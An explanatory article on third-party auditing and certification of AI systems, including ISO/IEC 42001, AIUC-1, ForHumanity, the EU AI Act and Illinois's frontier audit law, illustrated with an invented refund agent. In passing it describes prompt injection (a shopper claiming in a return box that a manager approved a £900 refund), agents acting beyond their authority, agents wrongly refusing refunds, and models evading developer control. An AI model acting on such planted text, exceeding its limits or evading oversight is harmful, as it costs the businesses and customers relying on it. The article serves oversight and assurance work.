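# Third-party audits of AI systems and the limits of auditing against a fixed specification

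## What is a third-party audit of an AI system?

A third-party audit of an AI system is an independent check on whether the system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, meets a set of written requirements. The auditor belongs neither to the organisation under audit nor to the people who will rely on the result, and the audit normally ends in a certificate or a report. Most of the methods and terms used in AI auditing are older than AI. They come from accountants, who audit company finances for investors and lenders, and from standards organisations, which developed a vocabulary for certifying manufactured goods and later extended it to services and management.

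The word "audit" has a looser meaning in AI than in either of those fields. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists the kinds of work called audits, including journalists probing a system from outside and company teams testing their own product before release. In one famous case, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and revealed racial bias (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). ProPublica's reporters were looking for harm, whereas an audit that leads to a certificate starts from a list of requirements agreed beforehand.

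An online retailer, invented for this example, uses an AI agent to handle refunds. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems.) The retailer rents access to the underlying model from the AI developer that trained it, its model supplier, and adds a prompt, the standing instructions on how to treat customers. It has also given the agent tools to read orders, issue refunds of up to £200, and exchange messages with a shoe manufacturer's agent so that the two agents can settle which company pays for faulty shoes. A member of staff has to approve any refund above £200.

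### Who does the checking

If the retailer's own engineers test the agent and declare that it follows company policy, they have done a self-assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, classes this as a first-party activity. It is still first-party if the retailer hires a consultant but keeps control of the work. An assessment by a customer is a second-party activity. For example, the retailer might inspect its model supplier before signing the contract, or pay a testing firm to inspect on its behalf. A third party must be independent of whoever provides the system and have no interest in using it.

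Sources disagree about whether regulators are second or third parties. ISO/IEC counts regulators that protect consumers as representatives of users, which makes them second parties, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies government agencies and regulatory authorities as third parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, likewise treats government testing institutes as third-party assessors.

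Verma and colleagues report that the public and other outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because each company runs them in its own way and few share the results. This is a reason to bring in a third-party auditor. But company staff can look at almost anything, whereas third-party assessors, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, often lack enough access to judge the risk.

### Audit, evaluation, attestation, certification, accreditation

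These words overlap in everyday use, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge what a company has actually obtained.

In an *audit*, someone gathers information about a thing and judges how far it meets existing requirements. For example, an auditor might pull fifty of the retailer's large refunds and check each one for a staff approval.

A *model evaluation* measures or describes what a model does, and it doesn't need a requirement to measure against. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested some models before release and found safety issues, which the developers then fixed. An evaluation can serve as evidence in an audit, but it doesn't establish what result is good enough.

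In accounting, an *attestation* is an auditor's signed opinion. Suppose a vendor of hiring software runs its own bias tests, and an outside auditor examines the records and signs an opinion that the tests met the criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls this indirect verification and contrasts it with direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is more efficient for large audits of companies that already have an internal audit team. ISO/IEC uses "attestation" more broadly, for any formal statement that something has met its requirements, including a company's statement about itself.

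*Certification* is attestation by a third party about a product, process, system, person or organisation. For example, BSI, a British certification body, certifies a company's arrangements for managing AI when it confirms in writing that they meet the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

*Accreditation* is an authoritative body's formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its accreditation from the Dutch equivalent. The retailer could be certified to that standard, but not accredited to it.

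*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses different vocabulary. It reserves "audit" for checks on the technology and uses "assurance" for checks on both technology and process, arguing that "audit" suggests punishment after the fact.

### The chain behind a certificate

An audit scheme consists of a specification (the written requirements, fixed before the audit, against which the auditor judges) and rules on who may audit, how they must do it, and what the resulting certificate or report means. The scheme owner, which can be a government authority, a trade association or even a certification body, develops and maintains the scheme. For AI management, ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for the audited organisation, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the requirements for the certification body. Accreditation bodies can assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 42006.

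Next in the chain is the accreditation body, which checks the certification body. The certification body audits the retailer, and the people who rely on the certificate come last. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2011), a rulebook for certification bodies that a newer edition has replaced, lists customers, governments, non-governmental organisations and members of the public among them. Accreditation bodies also check one another. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) reports that since 1 January 2026 these peer evaluations have fed into a single worldwide recognition arrangement under a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

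The retailer pays the certification body, which in turn pays the accreditation body. UKAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes fees that depend on the effort involved, with yearly assessments and a full reassessment every fourth year. The people who rely on the certificate pay only indirectly, through the retailer's prices. ISO/IEC acknowledged in the 2011 rulebook that payment by the client is a potential threat to impartiality, and ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, worried in particular about certification bodies with so few clients that each one matters to their income.

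ISO sells the text of its standards, so a customer who wants to know what the retailer's certificate required may have to buy the standard. This seems to conflict with the condition in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that audit criteria should be publicly accessible.

No one in the certification chain guarantees the outcome. The retailer, not the certification body, remains responsible for meeting the requirements. UKAS states that accreditation does not guarantee that a certification body will maintain a particular level of performance, and ISO/IEC notes that a certificate does not by itself create any contractual or legal guarantee. Certification without accreditation is legal in many sectors, and several bodies have told UKAS that fake certificates are increasing. UKAS advises buyers who doubt a certificate to check that the accreditation body belongs to the international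 arrangements, that the certification body's accreditation covers the standard in question, and that the certification body issued the document.

### Requirement, evidence, judgement

In a specification-based audit, the auditor checks whether each written requirement is met, rather than searching openly for harm. Suppose the specification for the refund agent requires a named employee's approval before any refund above £200 goes out. The auditor collects evidence on that requirement, which might include payment records for a sample of large refunds, the permission settings on the refund tool, and a staged return of a £250 pair of boots. The auditor then judges whether the evidence shows that the retailer meets the requirement, and records a nonconformity if it does not. ISO calls the requirement, evidence and judgement the audit criteria, audit evidence and audit finding, and sets out a routine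 for working through them.

Schemes favour this method because a second person can retrace it. ISO wants auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which is unlikely if each decides afresh what to look for. A shared list also makes results comparable. Two organisations with the same certificate have answered the same questions, though perhaps about quite different systems. The audited organisation can also dispute specific points. The retailer can argue that the auditor misread the £200 rule or drew a bad sample, and ISO expects the auditor to report any disagreement that remains unresolved. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds that regulators and buyers can act on a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, while a risk assessment typically ends in an open-ended list of concerns.

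How consistently auditors reach the same conclusion depends on how a scheme words its requirements, which ISO/IEC allows to be detailed or general. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a system meets the £200 rule, which is detailed, but they might well disagree about a general requirement such as "The agent shall treat customers fairly", which is equally permissible. ISO's text describes similar conclusions from similar auditors as an aim of good practice, not a measured result.

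Auditors work from samples, so no audit guarantees complete conformity, as ISO/IEC stated in 2011. The three steps also don't test whether the specification is complete, so an auditor can check every requirement in it without learning that one is missing.

### What exactly is under audit

The same steps apply to quite different objects, and it is easy to take a certificate for one as a certificate for another.

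An audit often examines an organisation's management system, the standards' term for the policies, roles, processes and records it uses to control an activity. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for such systems. A certificate shows that the management system meets the standard's requirements, that the organisation actually uses it, and that it is capable of achieving the policy and objectives the organisation has set for itself.

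An auditor can instead examine one version of a system, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt, tools and settings. This kind of audit is less standardized. In a proposal for a new standard, ISO/IEC reports that assessors have no common way to describe the AI system they are assessing, and that their descriptions differ in structure, terminology and detail, which makes outcomes harder to compare. Guidance on building assessment schemes for AI systems exists only as a draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), number 42007, which was open for public comment until 3 November 2026.

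An audit can also check a single public claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this verification and finds little of it so far, partly because companies rarely make claims specific enough to check. In a related case, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of a company's safety document so that it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

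### What a certificate for the refund agent would mean

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes audits guarantee and the narrower job that auditors do. For the refund agent, the size of that gap depends on the audit scope, meaning the organisation, system, version and uses that the certificate or report covers.

| What the auditor examined | What a customer could conclude | What stays open |
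|---|---|---|
| The retailer's management of its AI | At the time of the audit, the retailer had working policies, responsible staff and records for the AI systems in scope | Whether the agent decides refunds correctly |
| Version 3 of the refund agent | With its listed model, prompt, tools and £200 limit, that version met each requirement, on the evidence sampled | How version 4 behaves; anything the specification omits, perhaps including refunds that the agent wrongly refuses |
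| The claim "we paid 95% of approved refunds within two days last quarter" | The retailer's records support the figure | Whether the retailer approved the right refunds |

The model supplier may fall outside all three. The retailer's auditor can confirm which model the agent uses and test how the agent behaves with it, but will probably never see how the supplier trained the model or the results of the supplier's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model or system.

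An auditor can check which messages the retailer's refund agent may send and which offers it must pass to a human. But the shoe manufacturer is not the auditor's client and does not have to let the auditor inspect its agent. A certificate for the refund agent therefore covers only one side of the conversation, and a customer could not infer from it what the two agents will agree about a faulty pair of shoes.

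## Which voluntary schemes exist, and what does each one certify?

A company that wants an outside body to certify its AI can choose among several voluntary schemes, which certify different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 is an American scheme for AI agents, owned by a start-up that also insures them. ForHumanity, a non-profit, has written a family of schemes called Independent Audit of AI Systems, many of them built around a particular law. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs CertifAIEd, an ethics certification for AI products. *AI Assessment in Practice* (2024), a paper from the SAIA symposium, describes a joint academic and industry project's scheme for certifying the trustworthiness of individual systems.

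| Scheme | What the certificate attaches to | Who issues it | How long it lasts | Is the system itself tested? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | A certification body, accredited or not | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits (shorter checks) | Auditors may look at systems in scope, but do not certify them | The standard, for a fee; the audit report goes to the client |
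| AIUC-1 | A specific agent or product | AIUC, after an audit by a firm it has accredited | 12 months | Yes, at the start and then at least every three months | The requirements; certificates that holders list in a public registry |
| ForHumanity | A defined stretch of data processing with an AI component | A certification body with a ForHumanity licence | 12 months | Sometimes; documents can satisfy many requirements | A public version of the audit report, as far as the relevant law requires |
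| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product or service | IEEE's programme, using assessors it authorises | — | Assessors examine evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | The criteria |
| SAIA 2024 scheme | An AI system | A research project as of 2024 | — | Yes, with technical methods and metrics | A paper on the scheme |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the limits of a management certificate

UL, an American testing and certification company, sells audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) excludes certification of any separate product, output or application, as well as any safety certification. UL's auditors assess the AI systems in scope, but the certificate covers only the management system.

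Even if the retailer held such a certificate and it covered the refund agent, a customer could not tell whether anyone had tried to trick the agent into paying a refund it shouldn't.

### AIUC-1: what it requires of an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding and a plan to insure businesses against damage by AI agents, according to Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025). AIUC-1 is the company's standard for the agents themselves. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, argues that the established governance frameworks predate widespread concern about agents, whose wrong actions can cascade through connected systems. Schellman earns fees from AIUC-1 audits, but its argument fits the refund agent well enough. An agent that misapplies the returns policy sends the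 money before staff can correct the mistake, as they could if a chatbot had only misstated the policy.

The requirements fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a product that helps companies prepare for certification, gives a total of 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. A control is a concrete measure, such as a filter on outputs or an approval step. Two certified agents could therefore have quite different protections, because one company might adopt every optional control and another none.

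Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* highlights two risks that AIUC-1 covers and older certifications leave out. One is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a shopper might type into the "reason for return" box that a manager has already approved a £900 refund. The other is an agent taking actions that nobody authorised, which for the retailer would include issuing any refund above £200 without staff approval.

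Some of the safety requirements cover monitoring. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists an alert that flags high-risk outputs for human review, and ways for users to give feedback and for staff to intervene in real time. Other requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers must check whether they can get the agent to produce harmful outputs, including angry responses, high-risk advice, bias and deception, or to act outside its assigned task. For example, a refund agent should not recommend painkillers to a shopper who is returning boots and complains of foot pain.

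### How AIUC-1 tests agents

According to Zeltser, AIUC does the technical testing, while the accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the auditor's part as an operational controls audit of governance, policies, processes and controls.

In the technical tests, testers mostly try to make the agent misbehave. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, puts the number of simulated attacks in the thousands and describes the result as pass or fail. The accounting firm KPMG had an agent platform, aIQ Capture, certified, and CFO Dive reports that it went through more than 900 technical tests, covering hallucinations (confident false statements), high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other areas. The testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities.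 That result looks less clear-cut than a pass or fail, because there may have been minor vulnerabilities and somebody had to decide which ones counted as major.

Even if all 900 of KPMG's tests had been independent attempts at the same kind of attack, and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300 at the usual 95% confidence level. For a retailer with 100,000 refund conversations a year, that is more than 300 conversations. The tests were also spread over several kinds of failure, so each kind got fewer than 900. And real attackers don't pick their attempts at random, but repeat wording once they find that it works.

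Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas, and advises buyers to ask what specific testing was done for them. CompliancePoint's list includes outside testing for at least part of the safety area, so the answer will differ from control to control.

Under AIUC-1, testers return to the agent at least every three months between annual audits. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, says this is to keep up with AI capabilities, new research and real incidents. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, whose customer service agent holds one. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should also ask for the results of the latest retest. Whether four tests a year are enough depends on how often the agent changes.

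### Who decides the scope, and who earns what

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". Zeltser notes that the company seeking certification therefore decides what counts as an agent, which one to submit, and which tools, data flows and uses to include. The retailer could submit the refund agent with its order-reading and refund tools, but leave out the tool for exchanging messages with the shoe manufacturer's agent. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer who saw only the logo on the website would not know that half of a typical faulty-shoe dispute was out of scope. According to Zeltser, if the scope says only "the agent", without listing versions or tools, the certificate probably won't cover what the buyer uses.

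As in most certification, the company also picks its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC-1 differs in how many jobs the scheme owner does. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. In the ISO/IEC 42001 chain, separate bodies write the standard, accredit the certifiers, and issue the certificates.

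Zeltser compares AIUC's position with that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on bad agents they had certified. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself bears, and the Zeno.FM episode links the insurance to Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers take on risk. The incentive also works only for harms that lead to a claim. The retailer might well claim on its policy if fraudsters talked the refund agent out of £50,000, but probably nobody would claim if the agent wrongly refused £50,000 of refunds to shoppers who each gave up after a couple of messages.

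A customer could conclude from a clearly scoped AIUC-1 certificate that testers had recently attacked the refund agent and that an auditor had checked the mandatory controls around it. This is much more evidence about security than a management certificate provides, but it is still weak evidence that the agent decides ordinary refunds correctly.

### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering a certification that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls at a firm, such as a cloud host, that provides services to other firms. Its five subjects are security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy, according to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*. In a Type 1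 report the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed, and in a Type 2 report also whether they operated effectively.

Suppose the retailer allows only two engineers to change the agent's £200 limit. An accountant writing a Type 1 report would consider whether that restriction is well designed, and for a Type 2 report would look for records showing that nobody else had changed the limit over, say, six months. Neither report would show how the agent responds to a cleverly worded message, because SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents. AIUC-1's testers can find that the agent stays within its limit on the day of the test, even if weaknesses elsewhere in the company would let someone raise it the next morning. It therefore makes sense to buy SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together.

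The partners call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). A review of business risk could easily give low priority to problems that harm customers before they harm the business, such as a retailer keeping refunds it owes. The claim of independence is also questionable, because adding an accountant's examination does not by itself separate AIUC's roles as author, tester, certifier and insurer.

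Both sets of requirements are also changing. The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), and AIUC-1 changes every quarter. Anyone comparing two combined reports will need to check which edition of each set the auditors used.

### ForHumanity: drawing the boundary

ForHumanity takes more trouble than AIUC over what exactly the certificate covers. In ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems*, the object of an audit is the "target of evaluation". The audited organisation defines it, in its contract with the certification body, and each of ForHumanity's schemes lays down how. In the manual's example, the retailer would:

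- draw a diagram of the data flow, showing where customers' personal data enters and leaves and where the processing begins and ends;
- mark the AI component and describe its purpose and its place in the processing;
- list the systems and organisations inside and outside the boundary, and justify leaving out any neighbouring system that the agent depends on;
- state the legal basis for using the data, what kinds of data are involved, and where the processing physically happens.

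The definition must not mislead the people whose data the system processes. The retailer could still try to leave out the message channel to the shoe manufacturer, but it would have to give its reasons in writing, and the certification body could object to them.

ForHumanity's scheme for UK data protection law is stricter about suppliers. If a company's data processor (a firm that handles personal data on its behalf) supplies an AI component, the company has to show that the component has its own certificate. This addresses the problem that a retailer's auditor rarely gets to examine the supplier's work. But if the retailer's model supplier acts as its processor, the retailer can't obtain this certificate until the supplier has one, and a much larger supplier may see no reason to apply.

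### ForHumanity: dividing the duties

As scheme owner, ForHumanity writes and updates the requirements, trains and examines individual auditors, and licenses the firms that employ them. It does not carry out the audits. The certification body alone decides whether a company complies, and is liable if it falsely asserts compliance. National accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies, and ForHumanity can also inspect their reports and working papers. Where a law provides for it, a regulator approves the requirements.

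ForHumanity also separates advice from auditing. A consultant may help the retailer prepare, but the same firm may not both prepare and audit a client within 12 months, and an auditor may not sell an audit client any other services. Consultants and auditors may not routinely refer clients to each other. During the audit, the auditor is not supposed to coach the company on how to pass.

ForHumanity's income still grows with the number of audits, because licensees owe it fees when they earn revenue from a scheme, and auditors pay for their certification. Its conflict of interest is milder than AIUC's, though, because it does not decide the outcome of any particular audit and its manual describes no sale of insurance.

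ForHumanity describes its requirements as binary, meaning a company either complies or does not, but what counts as compliance depends on the wording. A company must meet any requirement worded "shall". It can decline a "should" recommendation if it documents why it considers the resulting risk tolerable, and for "may" it only has to record its choice and the pros and cons. A retailer could therefore decline a number of recommendations, document its reasons, and pass.

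Much of the evidence also consists of documents. Each requirement specifies a type of evidence, which can be a contract, correspondence, internal records, a procedure manual or a public document. Another type is "physical testing", which can mean reviewing records of past events, watching staff carry out a procedure, or running a technical test such as inspecting network traffic to see if it is encrypted. The certification body chooses which of these to use, so an audit could include physical testing without anyone sending the refund agent a message.

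The certification body writes a private report for the company and a public version whose contents depend on the relevant law. The report must record the scope, the inspection dates, and the software and hardware versions inspected. A customer of the refund agent could learn from a ForHumanity certificate where their data goes and where the audited processing stops. They could also conclude that the retailer met the mandatory requirements tied to, for instance, data protection law, but they would learn less about how well the agent resists attempts to fool it.

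### IEEE CertifAIEd and the SAIA scheme

Both of these also apply to a system. IEEE's criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, so a CertifAIEd mark on the refund agent would bear on whether customers can find out why it refused them and whether it treats some groups worse than others. IEEE also sells training and certifies individual professionals under the same name, but employing one of them does not make a retailer's agent certified.

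The SAIA scheme covers reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight, and pairs its requirements with technical methods and metrics. A customer could hope to get measured results about the agent, such as an error rate, from this kind of certificate. The ForHumanity auditor might have accepted a procedure manual instead.

### How many certificates are there?

Take-up in 2026 is hard to count, but there are examples. CFO Dive names the coding companies Cursor and Lovable as AIUC-1 holders alongside KPMG, and KPMG adds Fin and the legal AI company Harvey. In November the financial software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn it. Firsts in such narrow categories suggest that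 the market is young.

These names come mostly from companies' own publicity, and companies that fail an audit don't put out press releases. KPMG's announcement also mentions a consortium of more than 250 security leaders behind AIUC-1, but that figure counts supporters rather than certified companies. A registry would be a better basis for a count. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that helped develop AIUC-1, added the certification to its public STAR Registry, but listing is optional, so the registry can give only a minimum number of certified companies.

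The supply of auditors is better documented. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. On 4 November 2026, Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation for AIUC-1 as well. BSI also audits against both standards, so the retailer could have its management certified and its agent audited by the same firm. The accreditations don't show how many companies have done so.

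## What audits do laws and government agreements require?

The retailer can choose whether to buy any of the certificates described so far. Few laws require AI audits, and those that do are mostly new. None of the laws below would require the retailer to have its refund agent audited. The EU's strictest rules for AI systems on sale apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring but not refunds. Illinois will require audits of companies that train the most capable models, which might include the retailer's model supplier. Some laws cover a single use, such as New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software. The US federal government relies on a voluntary agreement with six companies.

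### The EU AI Act's two routes

Once its rules on high-risk AI apply, the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A conformity assessment is any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, whoever carries it out, so it need not be an outside inspection. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43 sets out two ways to complete the assessment.

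One is internal control, in which the provider assesses itself. Under Annex VI of the Act, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system does too, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

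The other route involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, can demand more tests or run its own, and issues a certificate if the system passes.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
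| Other stand-alone uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and set these dates, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone ones that involve notified bodies. If a software company sells the retailer a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool is high-risk, but the company can assess it alone, so a rejected applicant can't count on anyone independent having looked at it. Vietnam is stricter. According to the law firm Cooley, high-risk systems there must go through conformity assessment, audits and independent testing before deployment, and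 again after significant changes.

Even AI inside a regulated product does not always have to be assessed by a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers follow official standards instead, and the Omnibus clarifies that manufacturers keep this choice when the product contains high-risk AI.

The largest technology companies face more outside scrutiny. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and the Omnibus makes those audits part of the starting point for assessing AI systems built into these services. The European Commission's AI Office also supervises many systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. If one of those systems needs a third-party assessment before going on sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

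### Why the EU postponed its deadlines

The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The Omnibus, in force since July 2026, delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for products by 12. The European Union's two main reasons were that the standards detailing how providers should comply were late, and that the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were also late.

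These two delays made each other worse. Without official standards, the maker of a face recognition system cannot use internal control and must go to a notified body. But a national authority has to designate notified bodies, and where that authority did not yet exist, the maker could have had neither option.

Organisations that are already notified bodies under the laws on medical devices and other products may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months after the Omnibus took effect. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply. To keep doing this work, a body will need a designation under the AI Act itself, which it can apply for at any time.

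The new dates also exempt many older systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. The maker of the hiring tool could launch it in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private companies for years without any conformity assessment. In practice the exemption may be short-lived, because an AI product may not stay competitive for long without a significant change to its design.

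### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

The first of the missing standards has now appeared. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, describes EN 18286:2026 as a quality management standard for AI providers in any sector. It covers governance, control over the AI system's life cycle, and documentation. It supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system.

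A provider that follows an official European standard can gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. The presumption applies only if the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act, but its announcement does not mention publication in the Journal, so a provider would need to check for the reference before relying on the presumption. Without the reference, following EN 18286 is still useful evidence of good management, but it does not shift the burden of proof.

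Once the reference is in place, the presumption would cover only what the standard covers. The maker of the hiring tool could show that it has a proper procedure for testing the tool for bias, but whether the tool is in fact biased falls under the Act's other requirements. EN 18286 is the first of a set of standards, and others in the set deal with areas such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise covers the maker's procedures, not whether the tool is biased.

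### Illinois: an annual audit of frontier developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit, according to Cooley.

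The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audit for companies that pass two thresholds. They must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and they and their affiliates must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the computing threshold, and the Act would not cover it.

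The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and take place every year. They concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

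- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If the retailer's model supplier passed such an audit, the retailer would learn nothing about how well the model handles refunds.

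The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids either from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids any payment that depends on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. But the Act does not require accreditation, so no outside body confirms that the auditor is competent. It is also unclear which auditing standards count as generally accepted, since hardly anyone has done such an audit.

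The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The Act does not mention a right to test models, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to negotiate for that right or argue that "materials" includes the model.

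### Who writes the specification?

The Illinois auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The auditor must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

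The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. One topic is how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose one company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus, and another's requires them only once a model can guide an untrained person through every step. Both frameworks cover the topic, so an auditor could find that both companies had complied, even though the second would release models without safeguards that the first would require.

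The penalties make this worse, because a developer can be fined for breaking a commitment in its own framework but not for declining to make one. Competent lawyers will therefore advise companies to promise little and to word it loosely.

Some requirements discourage developers from writing weak frameworks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so a company that ignored them would have to say so. The developer must also publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Since every large developer has to publish its framework, outsiders can compare them and point out the weak ones. There is also a reasonable case for letting developers draft the details, because thresholds that legislators set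 in 2026 might make little sense for the models of 2029. Still, readers cannot judge how demanding a framework was from the auditor's verdict alone.

### What Illinois publishes and punishes

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

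The developer therefore initially decides how much the public and the regulator can read about its failings. Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators by exposing unresolved risks and gaps between policy and practice. A company that has read this warning will be tempted to redact heavily.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be penalized for skipping the audit as well as for breaking the framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue. The published report may well have more effect than the fine, if customers, investors and journalists read it.

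### California: approved auditors without compulsory audits

California's law starts with the auditors. Its final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a way to designate "independent verification organizations". These are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so.

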